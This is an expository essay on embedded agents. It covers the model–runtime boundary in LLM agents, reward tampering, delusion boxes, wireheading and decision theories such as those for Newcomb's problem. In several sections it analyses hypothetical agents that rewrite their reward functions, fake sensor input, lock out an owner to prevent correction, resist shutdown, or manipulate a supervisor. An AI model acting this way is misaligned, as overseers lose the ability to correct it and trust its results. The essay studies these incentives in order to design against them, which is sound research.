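Engineers sometimes build the boundary themselves. An agent based on a language model usually combines the model, which has learned to produce text, with a *runtime*, which is a program that people wrote. The runtime carries out the model's requests, such as searching the web or running code, and returns the results as text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the interface between the two the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body. It uses the term to describe how such systems divide control and makes no claim about minds.

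The line between the model and the runtime is unusually easy to find. The model affects the world only through text that the runtime can interpret, and information about its memory store, its permissions or the result of a search reaches it only if the runtime writes that information into its input. In the dynamic graph of such an agent, the record of text in both directions is, by design, very nearly a Markov blanket around the model. Brains have no comparable division, because the circuits that predict, remember and control muscles are densely connected rather than linked by a narrow channel of symbols.

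The cut lets developers log what crosses it, restrict the available tools and run the model's code in isolation. But anything that matters for control has to be put into words before it can cross, and small changes in the format of a prompt or tool description can noticeably change what the agent does. A model may therefore look less capable than it is until someone improves the runtime.

Designers can also strengthen the cut by limiting the model to services such as planning and checking, and leaving people to decide what to do with the results. Or they can weaken it by training one system to handle its own memory, choice of actions and recovery from mistakes, which may make the system more robust but also harder to constrain and audit. How the model was trained is a separate matter, since a model trained by reinforcement learning is still on one side of the cut if the runtime keeps control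 of the tools and memory.

Even a strong cut may not block all of a model's influence on the world. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists persuasion among the risks of limiting a model to services, because people who read its advice may do what it could not do through its tools. The graph then has a path from the model through those people to the world, bypassing the runtime's restrictions.

The question of which region is the agent also remains open. The cut separates the model from the runtime within the system that acts, so the agent might be the model alone, with the runtime as the nearest part of its environment, or the two together. The runtime often contains the rule for what counts as success, so this choice determines whether that rule is part of the agent or part of its environment.

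## Where the reward belongs once the agent is in the graph

In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a numerical reward with each observation, and the agent tries to maximize the total. In a physical machine, some component must compute this reward. An agent that is part of the same world may be able to change that component, so its best action depends on where the reward is in the graph and which arrows lead to it.

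### Ten steps of parcel sorting

A hypothetical machine has ten steps to sort parcels. A camera points at its output tray, which empties after each step, and the reward function gives 1 for each sorted parcel in the picture. The machine can sort one parcel per step, so it receives a total reward of 10 if it works throughout. It can also spend the first step rewriting the reward function to give 10 per step whatever the picture shows, and then stand idle.

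If the machine adds up the rewards it would actually receive, rewriting its reward function is worth 9 × 10 = 90. If it scores the same future with the original function, rewriting is worth 0, because the tray stays empty. The machine could also keep the original function and spend the first step hanging a photograph of ten sorted parcels in front of the camera. That function would then return 10 at each of the other nine steps, again totaling 90.

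There are four places to put the reward, and they make different plans best:

| Where the reward is | Paths from action to reward | What an optimal agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A utility node that nothing can alter | action → parcels → utility | Sorts parcels |
| A signal computed from the environment's state through a sensor | action → parcels → picture → reward; action → picture → reward | Hangs up the photograph |
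| A reward function that actions can reach | action → parcels → reward; action → reward function → reward | Rewrites the function |
| A reward function inside the agent, which it uses to judge plans | action → parcels → predicted reward; in some designs also action → later reward function → later actions → parcels → predicted reward | Sorts parcels, and may protect the function |

Each row shows only the paths that its placement of the reward creates. A real machine can have several of these paths at once, so a remedy for rewriting may not help with photographs.

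The utility node in an ordinary causal influence diagram is unalterable. In Holtman's terms, such a diagram can be a correct specification of what the designer wants, but it is a false theory of the machine if the machine maximises the output of a component that it can alter.

### A reward function within reach

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the reward function a variable. They write Θₜ for the function in force at step t and Sₜ for the state, so the reward is

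Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The next function, Θₜ₊₁, depends on the current function, the state, the agent's action and the function the user intends, Θ*. The arrow from Θ* represents the user's corrections. An action can now affect the reward through A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the path the user wants the agent to use, or through A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable for the sake of reward only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee the incentive. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

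In the paper's main example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent passes her. Two floor tiles also switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on them. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

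The graph does not determine which changes count as tampering, since the user's correction and the agent's trick both change Θ. Everitt and colleagues therefore add conditions under which the user expects the reward function to end up correct. In the grid example, the conditions are that the agent must not walk around the user or step on the tiles. Without them, stepping on a tile would just be a move that affects the score.

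### Judging the future by the present function

The remedy is for the agent to score every future state with its current reward function. At step k, it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Θₖ was set before the agent chose its action, so no path leads from the action to Θₖ. For the sorting machine, this makes rewriting worth 0 instead of 90. Everitt and colleagues call this method *current-reward-function optimisation* and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for a *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code.

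*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The program will type the command if it values whatever its future function will report. It won't if it judges outcomes by its present function and foresees how it would play afterwards, because the new function would give it no reason to win.

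However, the agent will use Θ₂ at step 2, Θ₃ at step 3, and so on. If the reward function changes, the agent may undo its own work, for example by removing rocks from the goal area to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, and they distinguish two kinds of agent by whether they take it into account when planning.

A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will follow the later functions. This creates the path

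A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

where R₃ is the reward according to the original function, Θ₁. The agent can therefore gain by controlling Θ₂, and the way to gain is to keep it the same as Θ₁. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions by Θ₁. Its planning graph has no arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, so it has no reason either to change the function or to protect it.

Both kinds of agent choose not to rewrite the function in the sorting example. The TI-considering machine predicts that it would then sit idle, so it values rewriting at 0. The TI-ignoring machine wrongly predicts that it would keep sorting for the remaining nine steps, so it values rewriting at 9, which is less than the 10 for not rewriting.

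TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents behave differently when someone else wants to change the reward function. Suppose the function rewards sorting by colour, but the owner wants sorting by postcode and will correct the function after step 5. The machine can spend one step locking the door to keep her out. A TI-considering machine expects a reward of 5 under the colour function if it leaves the door open and 9 if it locks it, so it locks the door. A TI-ignoring machine expects 10 with the door open and 9 with it locked, so it leaves the door open. Likewise, in the grid example, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent passes her and then gathers diamonds.

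If rewriting its reward function took no time, a TI-ignoring machine might do so by accident, because it would value rewriting at 10, the same as working. The next step's machine would then follow the new function and stand idle. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues proved that such agents are indifferent to modifying themselves. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by its present function, but noted that an agent that does this will resist correction. The 2019 paper presents a choice between protecting the function from accidents and letting the user change it. That conclusion seems better, since a designer who might have made a mistake needs to be able to correct it.

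The results also assume that certain arrows are absent from the graph. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions, and the score for a state must not depend on which function is in force. For TI-considering agents, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. The first condition fails if a trading partner can read the agent's code, and the agent may then have a reason to rewrite its reward function to look trustworthy. This is a serious restriction for an embedded agent like Emmy, whose surroundings may respond to her internal parts.

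### Treating the intended reward as unknown

An agent could also plan for a correction without resisting it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains that this is hard because an agent learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it will try to manipulate the process. He reports that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions.

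In the *direct learning* design that Everitt and colleagues describe, an arrow runs to the reward node from the intended reward function Θ*, which the agent cannot see or change. The user's corrections are data about Θ*. For example, the sorting machine might assign equal probability to its owner wanting sorting by colour and by postcode. If it sorts by colour until she arrives after step 5, and then does what she wants, it expects a total reward of 5 × ½ + 5 = 7.5. If it spends the first step asking her, it expects 9, so it asks, whereas the TI-considering machine locked her out.

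Every path from the data to the reward now runs through the agent's own later actions, so the agent's only incentive to influence the data is to make it more informative. This incentive can still cause harm, for example if the agent interrogates the user by force. The designer must also specify how the user's behaviour depends on what she wants (Θ*). The agent can't learn this relationship from experience because it never observes Θ*. If the designer specifies it incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

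Another design avoids this with a twin model. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and applies that function to what actually happens. In the grid world, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there, which would lead her to set the function to diamonds. The agent gains nothing by manipulating the user, because what it does to her in the actual world doesn't change the function it predicts. But it may also ignore a correction she makes only in the actual world.

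### The delusion box

None of this stops the machine from hanging up the photograph. The original reward function returns 10 per step when applied to the false picture, so the plan to hang the photograph still scores 90 when judged by the present function.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this kind of cheating with a *delusion box*. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment and changes observations before they reach the agent. At each step, the agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program d for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation oₑ, the agent receives

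o = d(oₑ)

Initially, d leaves observations as they are. A reward-maximising agent can program the box to report the highest possible reward, which we can set to 1. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds

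1 / (2 − r)

For the sorting machine, honest work yields a tenth of the reward that the photograph does, so r = 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.53. The machine may start choosing the photograph before that threshold, because the calculation makes generous assumptions about honest work.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent will also use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations can have the box produce observations that satisfy the goal. An agent that wants to predict its observations can have the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Both have to replace what they see and so stop observing the world, whereas the reward-maximising agent can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, since it learns little from a sequence it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results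 but do not fully prove all of them.

They then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent either stays as it is or turns into a simple program that makes the box report a reward of 0. An optimal reward-maximising agent then receives full reward exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The rewritten sorting machine might also try to stop anyone from switching it off or restoring the old function, because each further step is worth 10 to it.

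### Rewarding beliefs instead of pictures

Bill Hibbard's answer to the delusion box is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world. In Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first infers a model q from its history h of actions and observations. The utility of that history is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. A film on television changes what he sees without changing his view of how the dogs are.

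The sorting machine's history includes the action of hanging up the photograph. A machine with a good model therefore assigns almost no probability to parcels being in the tray, and the photograph is worth about 0. In the graph, the reward now depends on the picture only through the machine's belief about the tray.

But the designer has to write the utility function before the machine has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as images or text, to match to structures in the model. *The Pointers Problem* likewise treats human utility as a function of hidden variables in a person's causal model, and says the conceptual difficulty is pointing to the right variables. Hibbard shows that his method works in two small examples, but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The method would also fail if the model were wrong, although *Wireheading,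 the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a wrong model has simpler problems, such as shooting itself because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and colleagues found that this method moves the earlier problem to the model. If the agent encodes 90 per cent confidence that a task is done as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and later training reverses the order, a reward function that uses the first number would encourage the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its model, as it preserved its reward function. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

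The reward could also depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the reward could be positive only while the agent has followed that policy, so the photograph would get no reward. But anyone who could write that reward function could more easily program the policy directly.

### When the environment computes the agent

All these designs put the reward function or the agent's model in the graph but still have a decision node. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the decision node. It begins with an agent whose code and memory are in the environment, where the environment can alter them, but whose code runs on a separate, infinitely fast computer. It then moves the computation into the environment as well.

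Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and πₜ what the environment has made of it by step t. The value of a history is

V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ)]

where the sum runs over all possible πₜ. The environment's dynamics, or the best available estimate of them, give the probabilities ρ. The function u assigns a utility to each history, and γₜ is the weight on step t. The optimal agent is the initial program of at most l bits that has the highest V(π₁).

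No action appears in the formula, and after the first step nothing is maximised. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. In graph terms, there is a chain π₁ → π₂ → π₃ and so on, with arrows into a utility node and none out of it. The programmers intervene once, on π₁. (They are part of the environment too, as Orseau and Ring point out.)

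The utility function belongs to the definition of V and need not exist anywhere in the agent. For example, the world might be a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and the agent might be the initial pattern in one square region. Its utility is 1 for as long as a smaller pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial pattern avoids them. It might do so without containing any description of its heart, and it might drift away from its original cells.

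For the sorting machine, a designer would compare complete programs. If u counts the parcels actually sorted, a program that sorts scores 10 and one that rewrites an internal reward function and then does nothing scores 0. The highest-scoring program might have no reward function at all. Here u is again the unalterable utility node, and it removes the path through the reward function because that function no longer determines which program is best. But a designer could still choose u badly. If u depends only on a counter on the machine, the highest-scoring program may be one that alters the counter.

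We can use the formula to compare programs, but it doesn't give us a method for finding one. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know too little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. They also show that when the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-maximising agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any such agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all others a reward of 1.

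### Goals about states, observations, actions and internal states

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* restores the boundary between agent and environment and examines which variables a goal can be about. In its version of the perception-action loop, a utility node can have an arrow from the environment's states, the observations, the agent's internal states or its actions, or from several of these.

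Suppose the sorting machine understands its situation perfectly. If its utility depends on the state of the tray, it sorts parcels. If its utility depends on the picture, it hangs up the photograph. If it depends on a number in the machine's memory, the machine changes the number by any available means. If it depends on the movements of the machine's arm, the machine keeps making sorting movements even when there is nothing to sort.

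An agent that takes control of its own reward is usually said to be *wireheading*, a term that comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* argues that the term is confused, because agents that change their observations or internal states are simply achieving goals about them. This is right about the agent, but the term is still useful to a designer who wanted the agent to sort parcels.

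We usually can't tell from behaviour which kind of goal an agent has. Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, apparently because she cares about the real world. But she would behave the same way if she cared only about her observations and intensely disliked the observation of going in. The post suggests choosing the simpler description or looking inside the agent. In simple cases, the mechanism experiments of Kenton and colleagues could also tell the two kinds of goal apart. For example, we could disconnect the camera from the tray and see whether the machine still adapts to changes in how it can fill the tray.

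Rewards in training can't separate these goals, just as they can't separate schemers from fitness-seekers. A machine that cares about the picture gets the same reward as one that cares about the tray, until the first machine discovers that it can fake the picture.

A goal can also be about the agent's own decision function, the rule that maps its internal states to actions. Suppose an assistant seeks a supervisor's approval. If it chooses actions for their consequences, it may persuade her that it is conscious and deserves high marks. If it instead tries to implement the decision function she would approve of most, it has no direct reason to tamper with her marks, and she would disapprove of an openly manipulative function. But it might still implement a function that only looks safe.

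This proposal depends on the Cartesian boundary, which the post accepts is a feature of the model and not of the world. An agent that came to see itself as the whole universe would no longer distinguish a goal about its internal states from one about the environment. The model also leaves out anything that a change of decision function might imply about the world other than through the agent's actions. The post describes including these implications as an open problem.

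## Whether an agent inside the graph can treat its own choice as an intervention

An agent's choice can be evidence about things it doesn't cause. If Emmy leaves the house with an umbrella, a neighbour can infer that she probably saw clouds. The intervention do(A = a) discards such evidence because it cuts Emmy's action A off from the procedure that produces it. But when Emmy really acts, that procedure will still produce her action.

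She could instead condition on each action, as the neighbour does. This fails if she already knows what she will do. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an action she is certain not to take has probability zero, so

P(B | A = a) = P(B and A = a) / P(A = a) = 0/0

An ideal Bayesian reasoner assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knows its own deterministic program and its inputs, it therefore knows its own action and always faces this problem.

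### A proof that ten dollars is worth nothing

An agent that reasons by formal proof has no probabilities to divide, but it can make a stranger mistake. In the *five-and-ten problem*, it can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Its program searches for a long time for a proof of a sentence of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

"If I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y."

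If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The universe is a second program that pays out the value of the bill the agent takes. Each program can refer to the other's code, so the agent can prove things about itself.

In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. An agent that takes the five therefore makes the sentence "if I take the ten, I get 0" true, so a proof of that sentence may exist, even though this seems impossible.

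Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the agent searches long enough to find it.
2. The agent then takes the five.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

The agent can prove step 4 for itself. Löb's theorem (Martin Löb, 1955) states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So the agent can prove P, and it takes the five once it finds the proof, even though every sentence it has proved is true. More thinking time doesn't help, because a long enough search will find the proof.

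The program may seem rigged, because it takes the five as soon as it finds a proof and the ten only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that accepts any proof about what the two bills are worth and takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if we replace the universe with a more complicated program that does the same thing, the proof of the face values gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

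An intervention avoids the mistake. The universe's equation is U = A, so setting A to 10 gives U = 10, whatever the agent's program would have returned. But someone first has to identify which part of the world is A. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this problem looks easy to us because we wrote down the universe with a hole for an agent, which already solved most of it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, have a similar doubt about graphs in which the agent's action is a single, indivisible node. They accept such graphs as a practical shortcut, but say it isn't clear that the graphs let an agent identify the best action.

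### Choosing by a model of the consequences

Garrabrant's formula for an agent is (A → B) → A, where A stands for actions and B for outcomes. The arrows are functions, not causes. The inner function, A → B, maps each action to an outcome. The agent takes that function and returns an action.

Suppose a woman can invest any amount up to one dollar, and the investment pays back one and a half times what she puts in. Write M for the payout rule, A for her investment and B for the payout:

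M = "pay 1.5 times the investment"

A = the amount a that makes M(a) − a largest

B = M(A)

She invests the whole dollar. The causal graph has the arrows M → A, M → B and A → B, and no loop. Her investment depends on the rule that links investments to payouts, but not on the payout itself, which comes later. In a mechanised graph, M would be the mechanism variable of B.

If someone replaces the rule with one that pays a dollar whatever she does, she invests nothing and collects the dollar. A model in which A has no parents and is fixed at one dollar makes the same predictions as the other model under the original rule, but after the change it wrongly predicts that she keeps investing.

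*Riffing on the agent type* distinguishes two readings of the formula. The inner function can be the agent's belief about consequences or the actual way that actions lead to outcomes. A reader of *a greater than b greater than a* explains how the two differ. If k is the agent's method of choosing, f its prediction and t the truth, the agent aims at f(k(f)) and gets t(k(f)). If the woman believes the investment pays 1.5 times her stake but it pays 0.8 times, she aims at $1.50 on each dollar and gets 80 cents. A graph of her mistake needs separate variables for f and t, with an arrow from t to f if she can learn.

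The formula assumes a function with a sensible value for every action, which the agent with the two bills lacked. The woman calculates the result of investing nothing by substituting 0 for A in the equation for B. This is do(A = 0), applied to a model that contains the payout rule but not her own rule for choosing. If she adds her own rule, the model implies that she invests a dollar, which contradicts the supposition that she invests nothing. The structure avoids a loop because the model does not include her act of consulting it.

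Two participants in an online discussion of causal decision theory disagreed about whether to accept this omission. One proposed that anything that can perform do-operations on a causal graph is an agent relative to the situation the graph describes. The other wanted an agent that knows it is an agent, which means it has a model of itself and belongs inside the graph. Nothing in physical reality labels an agent's parts as special, so on this view an agent should model itself the same way it models everything else. For example, it shouldn't matter to an agent whether it rewrites its own code or builds a successor that runs the new code.

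The second participant also hoped that a probability distribution that included the agent would already contain information about interventions, making a separate causal model unnecessary. The result of Baltieri and colleagues counts against this, since even a perfect joint model does not necessarily determine what would follow from actions the agent never takes.

The two positions can be reconciled because a choice counts as an intervention only relative to a particular model. An agent can perform do-operations on its own small model and still be an ordinary part of someone else's larger graph. It can rely on the small model to choose well as long as nothing the model omits connects its choice to the outcome by another route.

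### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard case of such a connection in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box.

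If she conditions on her choice, her expected winnings are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

If she treats her choice as an intervention, it tells her nothing about the opaque box. Let q be the probability she gives to the million being there before she chooses. Then the expected winnings are

one box: 1,000,000q

both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

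so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is. The predictor doesn't need to be anywhere near perfect for the two methods to disagree. Conditioning favours one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws the problem with mechanism variables. The woman's decision rule D̃ has an arrow to her decision D and another to the predictor's mechanism P̃, which determines the prediction P. Both D and P have arrows to her winnings U. From D we can learn about D̃, and so about P̃, P and U. The intervention do(D) cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, which leaves only the direct effect of the decision on her winnings.

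She could also intervene on the rule. Under do(D̃ = "take one box"), the predictor puts the million in the opaque box with probability 0.99, so her expected winnings are 990,000. Under do(D̃ = "take both"), they are 11,000. Conditioning gives the same figures because her decision reveals her rule exactly.

Everyone agrees that once she has taken both boxes, she should be 99 per cent sure that the opaque one is empty. The program that imitated an expert went wrong at this step by updating on a coin toss that had no connection to the prize. The woman's choice is connected to the million, and the dispute is over whether that connection gives her a reason to choose one box.

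### Decision theories as places to intervene

A participant in another online exchange remarked that the only necessary difference between the rival decision theories is the node on which they do surgery. MacDermott and colleagues turn this idea into a classification, in which *evidential decision theory* conditions on the decision, *causal decision theory* intervenes on the decision, and *functional decision theory* intervenes on the decision rule.

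In the first, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the woman would take one box if she saw the million there. Once she sees the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so evidential and causal decision theorists both take the extra thousand. But people who would do so rarely see a full box. On average they win 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars. Someone who could commit in advance to taking only the full box would win an average of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars, where the second term is the thousand she can still take if the other box is empty.

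An *updateless* agent acts as it would have committed itself to act, even if it never had the chance to commit. MacDermott and colleagues show that such an agent must both evaluate whole decision rules and stop conditioning on what it has observed. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent that evaluates rules but conditions on seeing the million will still choose a rule of taking both boxes.

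The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Here it matters whether an intervention on the decision rule changes one copy or both. An engineer could alter the compiled program in one machine, which would change only that copy. We could also imagine the shared source code compiling differently everywhere, which would change both. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph with the second kind of intervention *logical-causal*, and functional decision theory uses such a graph.

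| Theory | Operation | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Condition on the decision and the observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Intervene on the decision, condition on the observations | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful functional | As causal, in a logical-causal graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Condition on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
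| Updateless causal | Intervene on the decision rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Intervene on the decision rule in a logical-causal graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateful functional decision theory reverses the arrow between the agent's rule and its decision, so the agent's choice has a logical effect on its rule and, through the rule, on the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues had not seen this theory described before.

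Each theory also needs different evidence. An evidential decision theorist can watch similar people face the boxes and record what they take and what they win. A causal decision theorist needs a randomised trial in which experimenters tell people what to take and the predictor can't foresee the instructions. An updateless causal theorist needs a trial that assigns rules instead of actions. A functional decision theorist needs to know how the world would look if a piece of source code compiled differently everywhere, and nobody can yet say what experiment would show that. MacDermott and colleagues call this the theory's epistemic problem and think a solution would need something like a formal theory of logical causation.

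Ordinary causal graphs may not support an intervention on what the twins' source code does. Garrabrant writes in *Saving Time* (2021) that Pearl's framework isn't ready for graphs in which some nodes are abstract versions of others. What the source code does is an abstract version of what happens in each machine, so it can't change while what happens in both machines stays the same. Updateless evidential decision theory avoids this problem because it only conditions on choices and doesn't intervene on them. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers regard as poorly defined.

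### The case for taking both boxes

A causal decision theorist will reply that the million is either in the box or not by the time the woman chooses. A friend who could see inside would want her to take both boxes, whatever he saw. She can affect only whether she gets the thousand, and it would be odd to turn it down because doing so is evidence that the million is there.

Defenders of taking one box ask why, if two-boxers are so rational, they aren't rich. People who take one box almost always leave with a million, and people who take both almost never do. The philosopher David Lewis answered in 1981 that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. The million was never there for those who took both boxes, so their choice did not lose them the money.

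Lewis's answer works for a single act, but it doesn't settle which rule an agent should have. If the woman could choose her rule before the predictor examined her, she would have an ordinary causal reason to choose "take one box", since that rule would bring about the million. The mechanised graph doesn't show this difference in timing because D̃ stands for both the rule the predictor examined and the rule she acts on. A dynamic graph would have a separate variable for each. Taking one box is better under an intervention on the earlier rule, but if only the later rule is changed, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, as it is under do(D).

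The two variables have the same value if nobody can edit the agent between the prediction and the choice, which is a reasonable assumption for many programs. But equal values don't make them the same variable, and someone who thinks a choice can change only what comes after it will intervene on the later one. Designing an agent that will meet such predictors happens before the prediction, so even a designer who accepts causal decision theory has a reason to build an agent that takes one box.

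### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Conditioning on an action requires a probability for it. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to the options it is still deliberating about. One argument is that betting odds can't measure such probabilities. A woman who gives probability 0.7 to taking the ten-dollar bill should accept a bet on it at matching odds, but she can guarantee that she wins by taking the bill. Causal influence diagrams fit this view, because a decision node has no distribution until an agent supplies one. The agent with the two bills would also have avoided its problem if it had never reasoned about which bill it was going to take.

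The argument is convincing for an agent's current choice, but less so for its later choices. A dieter deciding whether to buy a cake has to predict whether she will eat it at midnight. The TI-considering sorting machine made predictions of this kind when it locked its owner out. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning generally works this way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow. Spohn himself later argued that even causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem.

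An agent may also hear someone else's prediction of its action. Suppose a predictor announces what a man will do and he always does the opposite. An accurate prediction has to match his action, but his action always differs from the prediction, so the equations have no solution and no accurate predictor could make the announcement. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such loops by letting predictions depend on an agent's rule, such as what it would do if it saw a full box. Demski and Garrabrant point out the opposite danger for a man who does whatever he hears predicted. Either announcement would be correct, so the predictor can control him by choosing which one to make.

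### Beliefs that make themselves true

An agent can also have more than one self-consistent set of private beliefs about itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent at a fork that is confident it will go left. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, which would make other things go badly too.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the left path is worth 5. The right path is worth 10 to a working agent and 0 to a damaged one. A ray strikes with probability 0.001 and always sends the agent right. If s is the probability that a working agent goes right, then conditioning on going right gives an expected value of

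10 × 0.999s / (0.999s + 0.001)

An agent that believes s = 0 calculates a value of 0 for going right, so it goes left. An agent that believes s = 1 calculates 9.99 and goes right. Each is correct about itself, but the one that goes left gets about half as much. Experience won't help that agent, because a ray had damaged it every time it went right.

The intervention do(go right) gives 9.99 for any value of s, because it cuts the arrow from the damage to the action. An agent does better here by treating its choice as an intervention, but in Newcomb's problem, agents who condition on their choice leave with more money. In both problems, do() discards the evidence that the action provides about its causes. At the fork, that evidence is about cosmic rays, which have nothing to do with a working agent's reasons for going right.

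Exploration can also change the agent's belief. If a working agent goes right at random one time in a hundred, the calculated value of going right rises to about 9.1, which is enough to change its decision. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploratory trips as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary trips.

Exploration gives the wrong answer when other people respond to the agent's rule. In another example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing once as a rare, random experiment might benefit the agent, since the interviewer couldn't foresee the theft or might overlook it as a one-off. If the agent stole regularly, it wouldn't get the job. The experiment measures the effect of changing one action, but the interviewer responds to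 the agent's rule, D̃.

### A model inside its owner

To predict itself exactly, an agent would need a model as detailed as itself. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". For example, a record of the exact state of every bit in a machine's million-bit memory would fill that memory, leaving no room to model the rest of the world.

The limit does not apply to source code, since a program can contain its own, as the agent with the two bills does. But if the program tried to predict its decision by running that code, the copy would have to run another copy, and so on without end. An agent therefore needs a shortcut for reasoning about itself, such as a proof or a rough summary of its habits. The spurious proof shows that a shortcut can be valid and still lead to a bad choice.

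A model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker trying to draw the route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. Probabilities can resolve some puzzles like this. A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than one half?", even if the program consults the same oracle. Suppose a program asks this about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half, and if it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with exactly that probability.

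### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use this idea to design agents that treat their own actions as something to predict. Such an agent considers many candidate "universes". Each universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. After a history h and an action a, the agent updates its weights by

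w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h)

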